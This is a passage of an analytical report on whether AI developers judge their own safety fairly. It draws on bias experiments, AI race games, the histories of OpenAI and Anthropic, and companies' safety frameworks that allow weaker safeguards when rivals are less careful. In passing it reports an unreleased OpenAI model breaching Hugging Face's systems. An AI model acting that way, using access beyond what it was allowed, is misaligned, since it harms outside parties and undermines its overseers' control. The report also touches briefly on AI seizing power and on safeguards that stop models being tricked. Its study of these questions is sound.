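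That is a small difference, less than half a case out of five. When the auditors worked out the correct figures themselves, those working for the company again leaned in its favour, but not by a statistically significant amount. Still, it is surprising that a line about who had hired them made any difference, because they had no real client to please and no fee to lose. Their background and the consent form may also have put them on guard against bias. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

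One obvious safeguard, having auditors work out their own figures before considering the company's, had no significant effect on how favourable they were compared with auditors who saw the company's figures first.

### Private judgements that stayed biased

The auditors answered hypothetical questions and had no reward for being right. Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments, with members of the public and students, to find out whether people believe their own partisan judgements. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The buyer and seller valued it, and their agents endorsed or criticised the valuation. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see.

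The instructions told the agents to make this private valuation as impartial as they could. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their own figure came within $3 million of that. In the first of the two experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. This gap was slightly larger than the gap between the prices they had recommended openly. If the agents had only been posturing, the gap should have shrunk once exaggerating could lose them the bonus.

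The agents knew that their roles had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were on average $4.2 million below the experts'. In the other experiment, agents could double their bonus by betting that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. Of all the agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

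Acting for a client was enough to bias agents' valuations, even when the agents had no financial stake in the result. In the first of these experiments, some agents earned a fixed $9 whatever happened to their client, some earned more if their client did well, and some hoped that the client would reward them afterwards. Their private valuations did not differ significantly between these arrangements. In the other experiment, every agent received the fixed fee, yet sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents valued it at $11.3 million.

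In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner had people play a prosecutor or a defence lawyer and then predict the court's ruling. Their predictions stayed biased even though the role had ended and accuracy would earn them a substantial reward. Spamann calls such bias "role-induced" rather than "self-serving" because it outlasts any motive for it. On this view, people who build a case for one side arrange the evidence into a coherent story that stays with them after the job is over.

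If money causes the bias, an AI company could reduce it by giving its safety staff no shares and no bonus tied to a launch. If working for one side is enough to cause it, those staff may still favour their employer. The experiments do not rule out an effect of money. They involved only a few dollars, whereas an AI employee's shares might be worth millions, and 56 agents spread over six groups are too few to detect a moderate effect of pay.

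The design also leaves some doubt about how the bias arose. Before writing their private valuations, the agents had seen and reported on their client's inflated figure, so they may simply have stayed close to it. The gap remained when Moore and colleagues controlled for the clients' figures, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. AI safety staff are in any case exposed to the same influence, since they work every day with colleagues who argue that the product is ready.

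### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Companies and professions often deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it, which is easy and leaves the conflict in place. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely, and some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when their interest was disclosed. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

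At least some of this exaggeration was probably a deliberate attempt to gain an advantage rather than self-serving bias. The experiment also involved brief dealings between strangers, and an adviser with a reputation to protect might behave better. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a developer's assessment of its own model becomes more reliable when the developer discloses a commercial interest in the result, because the disclosure doesn't tell readers how far to correct for that interest.

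### Why unsafe conduct alone does not reveal bias

All of these experiments measured what people believed, but observers of AI companies mostly see what the companies do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives a reason not to infer from a hasty launch that the company had underestimated the danger.

Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A player who chose Safe earned 1 point that round if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival also chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round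 had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

Players who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race did not face this risk. The screen showed both players' choices, progress and accumulated risk.

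The table gives the average number of points that a player could expect from choosing the same way throughout, worked out from these rules.

| Player / rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe / Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe / Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe / Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

In the 60% column, a player who expects the rival to choose Safe does better by choosing Safe too, with 59 points against 48.6. A player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe does far better by choosing Unsafe too, with 27.2 against 5.4. Two players who know the risk exactly can therefore both choose Unsafe and get less than half of what they would have had by both choosing Safe. In the terms of the deployment rule, each has acted on a high *h* and made no error in *k* or *m*, so neither has misjudged the technology.

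The results were less clear than the paper's title suggests. Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The findings about competition come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

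The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also seemed more likely to choose Unsafe, but the evidence for this is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out how players had behaved in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal.

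They conclude that unsafe development can arise because competition makes risks worth taking, and not only because people underestimate them. Their data are consistent with this, but they never asked players to estimate the chance of a setback, so they can't tell how much each explanation contributed. Bias could also help explain the failed prediction. Someone who responded accurately to the stakes should usually have been more careful at 90% than at 60%. The players may have been matching their rivals and paying little attention to the risk, or some of them may have believed that the setback would happen to someone else.

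The game also differs from the AI race in who suffers. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, and coming second was safe. Losing the AI race would not protect a company from a catastrophe that harms everyone.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built a mathematical model of firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence, described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). In the model, as more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them anyway, so they might as well try to win. An executive who warns of disaster while investing billions therefore need not be deceiving himself or anyone else, and may think his own system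 is just as dangerous as his rivals'.

Evidence of bias therefore has to come from estimates rather than launches. The two explanations also call for different remedies. Better estimates would not have helped the players in the 60% group, who could already see the risk on their screens. They needed a reason to expect their rivals to be safe. In the Chicago model, a company can provide one by credibly committing to move cautiously, and its competitors should then slow down too. That response depends on competitors fearing catastrophe, and Karnofsky doubts that enough real ones do.

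## AI companies founded because others were not trusted

Someone who thinks the existing AI developers are reckless, and doubts that anyone can persuade them to slow down, can start a more careful company. OpenAI and Anthropic both began this way, and xAI and Safe Superintelligence each had a founder who had left OpenAI. A new company has no models and no track record, so its claim to be safer rests on what its founders think of themselves and their rivals.

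### OpenAI as the alternative to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a lab that would build the first general AI and treat safety as a "first-class requirement". According to The Verge (2026), the exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI include an exchange between them from that June. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence from the case shows them agreeing to build AI more responsibly and safely than the profit-driven companies behind Google and Facebook.

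Their evidence against Google seems to have been thin. Musk testified that he once asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Even if Musk remembers this accurately, Page's attitude is little evidence of how the researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would have handled a dangerous system. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, has put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", so at least one of the lab's leaders took the danger seriously. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds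 It, Everyone Dies*.

Musk also advised his colleagues in February 2016 that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That is reasonable advice for a business, but overestimating competitors inflates the estimate of *h*, the chance that a rival gets ahead, and so makes the deployment rule favour going first.

OpenAI's founders initially tried to protect their judgement. Altman suggested paying researchers in a way that didn't depend on what they built, to reduce conflicts of interest. He also planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. But the founders wanted to beat Google, which meant competing with it, including for staff. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000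 a year.

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote in an email that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year to be in the business of building safe AI. He wanted to expand its cluster from 600 to 5,000 of the specialised chips used for training as soon as possible, and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, but it was not. OpenAI (2024) published the email in a post defending itself against Musk. According to the post, Musk and the other founders agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, and Musk left in 2018 after they refused him control of it. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with capped returns in 2019.

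OpenAI had an obvious interest in choosing emails that made Musk look bad, but the emails still show how the original argument for the company led its founders towards speed. If the danger is that Google builds advanced AI first, outspending Google can look like a safety measure.

### The companies that came out of OpenAI

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, an early large language model. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic. According to The Decoder, he says he left because he no longer trusted the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases. He says technical disagreements were not the reason. In a Bloomberg interview covered by Business Today (2026), he asked why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

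Amodei had worked at OpenAI for years, so he had much better evidence about it than Altman and Musk had about DeepMind. But he also had personal grievances. Another article in The Decoder describes him as feeling repeatedly sidelined and resenting being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. A history of the rift in To Vima, based on interviews with people at both companies, traces the tension back to a group house in San Francisco in 2016. These grievances give him a reason, besides safety, to interpret ambiguous evidence against OpenAI. They don't show that he was wrong, since untrustworthy leaders might well cause both personal grievances and justified distrust.

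Others have since raised similar concerns. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described worries about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* adds that Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, had described him as telling different people opposite things. Altman testified that he was honest. The court didn't settle who was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The judge also didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. An executive's honesty is only indirect evidence of how safe the company's models are.

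Anthropic later raised billions from investors including Amazon, Salesforce and Google, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Altman and Musk had started OpenAI so that Google would not win, and eight years later Google was helping to fund Anthropic, which was meant to improve on OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* reports that the company's reputation for safety helps it win business from large firms, so Anthropic would have a reason to call itself careful whether or not it was.

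Musk, who had seen OpenAI's early years from the inside, founded xAI in 2023. In his case against OpenAI, he argued that its leaders had betrayed its mission, and he told the jury that it had been a nonprofit because of his concern about safety. Yet Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* notes that he set up xAI as a for-profit company. In June 2025, a month before xAI's chatbot Grok called itself Hitler, Musk explained why he was building AI himself. He did not claim to be safer than anyone else. He said that it was happening whether he took part or not, so "you can either be a spectator or a participant".

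Sutskever also left OpenAI, and in 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a name that implies safety sets the company apart from its rivals. He probably knew OpenAI's research as well as anyone, so he had good evidence about that rival, but not about how his own company would behave under the same pressure. Seven years earlier, he had thought that building AI safely meant having the best results in the field every year.

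### The argument for a careful developer at the frontier

Karnofsky gives a detailed defence of building such a company in his interview with 80,000 Hours, where he speaks for himself and not for Anthropic. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not careful people build it.
2. A careful company does less harm than the company whose place it takes.
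3. It can compete at the frontier and remain careful.
4. It can make other developers safer, through its inventions, its example and its influence on regulation.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the race.

Altman assumed in 2015 that powerful AI was coming anyway, and Karnofsky thinks the same because too many companies want to race. Karnofsky's critics give this some support. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, also from the supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, argues that companies often benefit from cutting corners. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and Boeing played down a flaw that led to two fatal crashes, yet both are still very large companies. If this is right, nobody can count on reckless AI companies to fail on their own.

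The claim that a careful company does less harm than the one it displaces depends directly on a comparison with rivals, so self-serving bias is most dangerous when judging this claim. The claim also holds only if the new company takes customers from its rivals rather than mostly finding new ones.

Karnofsky used to doubt that a company could be both competitive and careful, and worried that Anthropic would either become irrelevant or end up acting like everyone else. He now thinks it has managed both, partly because many of its best people joined because they wanted to work on safety. Their talent gives the company some slack to absorb the "safety tax", the money and effort that safety work takes. He also thinks good engineering can make the tax small, much as years of research made solar power cheap. But when his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that fiercer competition might use up this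 slack, Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility".

The strongest part of the argument is probably that the company can make other developers safer, because this relies least on the company's opinion of itself. Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. If other companies adopt the technique, the world may be safer even if Anthropic is no more careful than they are. A developer can also publish evidence of how its models behave, which could be useful even if no competitor changes its behavior. Amodei has told Congress that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. Karnofsky concedes that people disagree about some of the techniques that have already spread. For example, training models on human feedback makes them more useful as well as better behaved, and critics see it as a commercial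 innovation.

### How much a new company speeds up the others

The downside of speeding up the race gets less attention than the benefits and is hard to measure. Karnofsky guesses that progress would slow only slightly without the whole group of people who share his worries, and he does not quantify the effect. He would welcome the slower pace but thinks losing their influence would do more harm.

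A new company can bring in money and researchers, bid up salaries and frighten its rivals into moving faster. OpenAI's early emails describe a bidding war with DeepMind and a demand from Musk for a "high sense of urgency". In the Chicago model, too, each extra firm pushes the others to move faster. Unless it drives another company out, the newcomer also adds one more developer that might wrongly judge its system safe. If each has an independent 20% chance of that error, going from four developers to five raises the chance of at least one error from 59% to 67%.

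The table gives a rough estimate of how much acceleration would cancel out the benefit of a new company's entry, measured in lost months of safety research. It assumes that the company takes a quarter of the market from its rivals, and that the overall risk is the average of all the companies' risks, weighted by market share. It also assumes that Tan's formula for safety research holds and that ten years of research would bring the risk down to 10%. Losing a month of that research then multiplies the risk by about 1.02.

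| The new company | Risk compared with no entry, before any speed-up | Months of speed-up that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Half as risky as its rivals, and its inventions cut their risk by 5% | 84% | 9 |
| Half as risky, but rivals copy nothing | 88% | 7 |
| No safer than its rivals, but its inventions cut their risk by 5% | 96% | 2 |

In the first row, the new company contributes 0.25 × 0.5 and the others 0.75 × 0.95, which adds up to 0.84. All these inputs are invented, but they illustrate how a company's opinion of its own safety affects how much acceleration it will accept. If its founders believe they are in the first row but are really in the third, they might accept a six-month speed-up as worthwhile when it leaves the world worse off.

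Averaging the risks may also overstate the newcomer's benefit. Wiblin suggested that the most reckless company at the frontier might decide the outcome, however careful the others are. In that case, taking market share from rivals would not by itself reduce the risk. If the inventions still cut the most reckless company's risk by 5%, less than three months of speed-up would cancel the benefit.

Karnofsky replied that careful companies with powerful AI could contain the AI of careless ones, because the side with most of the resources usually wins, as the police generally do against criminals. He added that the careless companies need to be behind, "because if they're not, then we do have a problem". This argument gives careful companies a reason to stay ahead, which makes it harder for them to avoid speeding up the race.

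### What the critics say

Soares and Yudkowsky reject the argument at a more basic level because they don't think any team using anything like current methods could build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without causing a catastrophe. Under the deployment rule, *a* and *b* would both be close to 100%, so no developer could be safer than its rivals by the margin the rule requires. If *h* were 0.9, for example, a developer would have to get its own risk below 90% before it had a case for going first.

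They also think people judge Anthropic against its rivals rather than an absolute standard. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. By comparison, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A company could be the safest in a reckless industry and still be unsafe, and talking only about marginal risk can hide that. They think a company that believes it has no choice but to race should be begging world leaders to stop the race.

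Karnofsky would prefer a world in which developers had to make a strong safety case before going further, and he often says so. He doubts that saying it more loudly would change much. He thinks that if Anthropic had campaigned for a licensing system when others in AI safety were excited about one, it would have lost credibility without getting the law passed. This belief is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but it may still be right. Outsiders can't easily test it, because it depends on how politicians would have reacted to a campaign that never happened.

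The two sides disagree most deeply about whether partial improvements help. Karnofsky thinks that somewhat better training and monitoring make disaster somewhat less likely, and that AI systems with flawed values could still do useful work without trying to seize power. If he is right, even modest inventions could be worth a great deal. He describes the opposing view as one in which safety work achieves almost nothing until it passes a critical threshold. If that view is right and the industry is far below the threshold, Anthropic's inventions bring almost no benefit, while any speed-up in AI development still leaves less time.

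Soares and Yudkowsky also explain these companies by their founders' psychology. They write that some people in 2015 worried that controlling superintelligence might be very difficult, and "None of them founded OpenAI." In their account, those who did start AI companies had convinced themselves that it would be all right. Start-up founders tend to be optimists because pessimists seldom start companies. This selection resembles the winner's curse among developers deciding when to deploy.

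The selection effect is plausible, but this version is nearly circular, because if starting an AI company proves that someone didn't really understand the danger, no founder could count as a counterexample. Soares and Yudkowsky say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand, which is some evidence for their account, though they admit that much of it is guesswork.

Their stronger argument is that the reasons for racing change. AI researchers now often say that China will build the technology if they don't, which was not the reason OpenAI's founders gave in 2015. The emails show that by July 2017 Musk had raised China as "another reason to change course", when the founders were already considering a for-profit. Motivated reasoning becomes more likely when the feared rival changes but the conclusion that one must race stays the same, although a new threat can be a good reason to change plans.

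### Who joins, who stays and who leaves

A company with a founding story like these attracts people who believe it. Karnofsky says he would show a potential recruit a list of 20 things that Anthropic has done more responsibly than its competitors. Such a list can be sincere even if the company makes it to gain an advantage. OpenAI's first recruits also seem to have believed in its good intentions. Shortly before the launch, Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great and were daring DeepMind to make its offers, which "dont have 'do the right thing' on their side".

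Selection alone can fill a company with people who think it is safer than its rivals. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 qualified researchers think so and 700 don't. If 20% of the believers join but only 2% of the doubters, the company gets 60 believers and 14 doubters, so 81% of its staff think it is safer. If 10% of the believers and 30% of the doubters then leave each year, the share rises to about 88% after two years. An executive who thinks the company is safer will then find that most of her colleagues agree, even though nobody has changed their mind and the company has learned nothing new about its rivals.

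Karnofsky's career advice would strengthen this effect. He suggests eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety should work for the company they consider most responsible. This gives companies an incentive to behave well, because safety helps them recruit. It also leaves fewer people at the other companies to object to reckless decisions, and it surrounds those at the favoured company with colleagues who already accept its case. Karnofsky recommends that the other one or two in ten go elsewhere, but his impression is that people who did so tended to be disappointed. He also thinks companies often move other researchers into the jobs of safety staff who leave, so the number of safety staff is a poor measure of what a company has lost.

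Shares in the company also give staff a financial reason to stay and to believe in it. Wiblin put the stake of Karnofsky's family in the tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars, and said that ordinary staff might have millions. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate" and said that people shouldn't simply trust what he says. He also said he feels in his heart that he doesn't care about the money. He may be right, but Pronin and Kugler's research suggests that introspection is a poor way to find out. Altman's early plan to separate pay from what researchers built would have dealt with the financial problem, but not with loyalty to one side, which was enough to bias the agents whom Moore and colleagues paid a fixed fee.

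These accounts make selection plausible but don't measure it. Researchers could test for it by asking people how risky they think each company is before they apply for jobs, then following those who join, turn down offers or leave. If new recruits already favoured their future employer and their views then stayed the same, selection would explain why staff agree with their company. If they came to favour their employer more after joining, that would suggest bias, although they might also have learned something reassuring. Public resignations can't replace such a study because they leave out people who go quietly and people who never applied. Amodei, for instance, left OpenAI over trust, but his departure doesn't show how many colleagues shared his view and stayed.

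### What mutual distrust proves

Everyone in this history could be right to distrust the others. Page may have been careless about human extinction, Altman may have misled his colleagues, and Musk may have wanted control for himself. But the companies cannot all be right if each also claims to be the safest, and evidence of a rival's faults does little to support that claim. Amodei may have learned a great deal about what was wrong with OpenAI, but he could not have learned from that how Anthropic would behave once it had investors, rivals and a product to launch.

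Self-serving bias seems most likely to have entered when founders started a company because they did not trust existing ones. A new company has plans but no record, so its founders are especially likely to judge themselves by introspection, which shows them their own good intentions, while judging rivals by their conduct. That comparison will nearly always favour the founders. A fairer comparison would be with how earlier founders behaved after making similar promises. OpenAI is the obvious example, and Wiblin roughly estimates that it has lived up to perhaps 40% of its early promises.

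OpenAI's disappointing example suggests that a founder's confidence should count for little until the company has turned down something valuable for the sake of safety. One example doesn't show that every later company will also disappoint, and Anthropic's founders could learn from OpenAI's mistakes.

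## Safety policies that allow weaker safeguards when a rival is less careful

Several AI companies include comparisons with rivals in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted thirteen organisations with such a framework. At least six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker.

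### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets unusually detailed conditions for weakening safeguards when a rival is less careful. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and is meant to prevent severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models with "High" capability need safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys them, and those with "Critical" capability need such safeguards during development as well.

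A section headed "Marginal risk" makes an exception if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. The table shows the conditions and how far outsiders could check them.

| Condition | Who judges it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival has done this | OpenAI | Little, unless OpenAI publishes its evidence |
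| The change does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm | OpenAI | Little, since the clause does not define "meaningfully" |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change | Anyone | Whether an announcement exists, but not whether OpenAI made a change without one |
| OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's | OpenAI | Whatever information OpenAI shares to support the claim |

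All of OpenAI's conditions for weakening a safeguard require a judgement about risk, except the condition that it acknowledge the change publicly. A Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group may consult outside experts, but no outsider has to agree before OpenAI weakens a safeguard.

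Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). They focused on the sentence "we may adjust our requirements" in OpenAI's announcement of the new framework. The four conditions OpenAI listed directly after it are much stricter than the sentence suggests on its own.

Another passage in the framework has attracted less attention and has fewer conditions. When the advisory group decides whether any model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates by reviewing rivals' dangerous models and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may summarise or redact it. In this passage it does not promise to announce that a rival's conduct affected the decision, or to stay more protective than the rival. Relying on public evidence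 could also make rivals look more dangerous than they are, because their unpublished safeguards are left out.

Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out a more basic weakness in a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He argued that the framework is not much of a commitment because it barely specifies how much assurance the safeguards must provide. If the required standard is vague, a company can weaken its safeguards without breaking its policy or invoking a clause about less careful rivals.

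### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI mostly tightened its safeguards in 2026. In August, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training and extended its monitoring. It also promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and Axios described the rewrite as already under way in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

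Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, under the company's existing framework, its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described those practices again in November, but there was still no sign of a published replacement for the April 2025 version.

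There is no clear public record of OpenAI using the clause either. This is only weak evidence that it never has, because an acknowledgement might appear deep in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI would not have to acknowledge the advisory group's ordinary comparison with rivals.

OpenAI also has legal reasons to avoid using the clause. Williams and colleagues note that a company that recognises a risk, installs safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor would struggle to call the resulting harm unforeseeable. In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. The framework makes no exception for when a rival has weaker safeguards, and it rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also covers much smaller disasters, including any that cause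 more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, and both documents now apply. So if OpenAI weakened a safeguard because of a rival, the absolute risk from its own model would still have to be acceptable, which is also a judgement OpenAI makes itself.

### How four other companies compare themselves with rivals

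The table summarises the wording that Williams and colleagues found in four other companies' frameworks in October 2025. Any of these companies may have revised its policy since.

| Company | What the comparison can change | What the company compares its model with |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | How much security a model needs | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security |
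| Meta | Whether a model counts as a critical risk | A world without that particular model |
| Microsoft | How much extra capability it attributes to a model | Other tools and information, including open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| Amazon | How much extra capability it attributes to a model | Public research and existing tools, which might include rivals' models |

Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still argued that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry applies them.

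Meta's approach differs most from OpenAI's. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can affect only the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model that has reached the High threshold, not whether the model has reached it. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model may not reach the critical threshold, and Meta then has no requirement to relax and no change to announce. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

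Such a test could let two companies that have released equally dangerous models excuse each other, since each can say that an attack would have been possible without its own model. Williams and colleagues compare this to a man who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that its mine made no difference because the others would have made him ill anyway. Some courts would still hold all the owners liable.

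### Three judgements about a rival

To justify weaker safeguards, a company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerously capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how companies make these judgements. An error in any of these judgements could benefit a company that wants to save money or time.

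A company that overestimates what a rival's model can do gains an excuse to weaken its own safeguards. Companies struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and test results, which can exaggerate the model's capabilities or use methods that don't allow a fair comparison.

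OpenAI has since proposed limits on AI capabilities based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch.

Underrating a rival's safeguards is convenient for a company because it could justify weakening its own. Companies keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and testers who see only a model's answers may miss measures taken before its release. Two companies may also get equally good results from different techniques, so a missing technique does not prove that a model is less safe. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

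In the statement that InfoCom reports, OpenAI cited its pause in training as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. If OpenAI usually lacks this information, it will rarely be able to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

A company benefits if it underestimates how much weakening its own safeguards would add to total risk. It also benefits from setting a high threshold for a "meaningful" increase in risk, and it can set that threshold after it knows which answer it needs.

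Williams and colleagues warn that biases may lead companies to overestimate their own safety measures or underestimate their competitors', and that competition may make this worse. They do not measure either effect or give an example of a company that misjudged a rival in this way. The best evidence that such misjudgements could happen comes from the experiments with negotiators and auditors, none of which involved an AI company.

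A company raises its *k* in the deployment rule when it overrates its own safeguards, and raises its *m* when it underrates its rival's. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival protects well against a race to the bottom if the company's estimates are accurate, but not if it makes both errors.

Suppose companies A and B each stop 80% of attempts to misuse their models. Each has a clause like OpenAI's, overrates its own safeguards by 10 percentage points and underrates the other's by 10. A therefore believes it stops 90% and B only 70%. A lowers its safeguards to what it thinks is 75%, which is really 65%. B then lowers its own by the same reasoning.

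| | A really stops | B really stops | What the company that moved believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | |
| A adjusts | 65% | 80% | A stops 75%, B stops 70% |
| B adjusts | 65% | 50% | B stops 60%, A stops 55% |
| A adjusts again | 35% | 50% | A stops 45%, B stops 40% |

After each move, the company that made it sincerely believes it is still the more protective of the two. With accurate estimates, A could not have made the first move, because its safeguards were no better than B's. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters what information OpenAI would share to support its claim. Results from the same test on both companies' models would expose such an error, but a description of OpenAI's own safeguards would not.

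### When matching a rival adds no risk

Even a company that has judged its rival correctly may add to the total risk by matching it. Consider a terrorist who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, it may seem that removing the safeguards from another changes nothing. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to be true:

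- Misusers know about the less protected model. They may not, since its dangerous capabilities may not be public knowledge, and they may simply turn to the best-known product.
- They can switch to it easily. They usually can, but running an open-weight model takes computing power and some skill, and someone may already be using the safer company's product.
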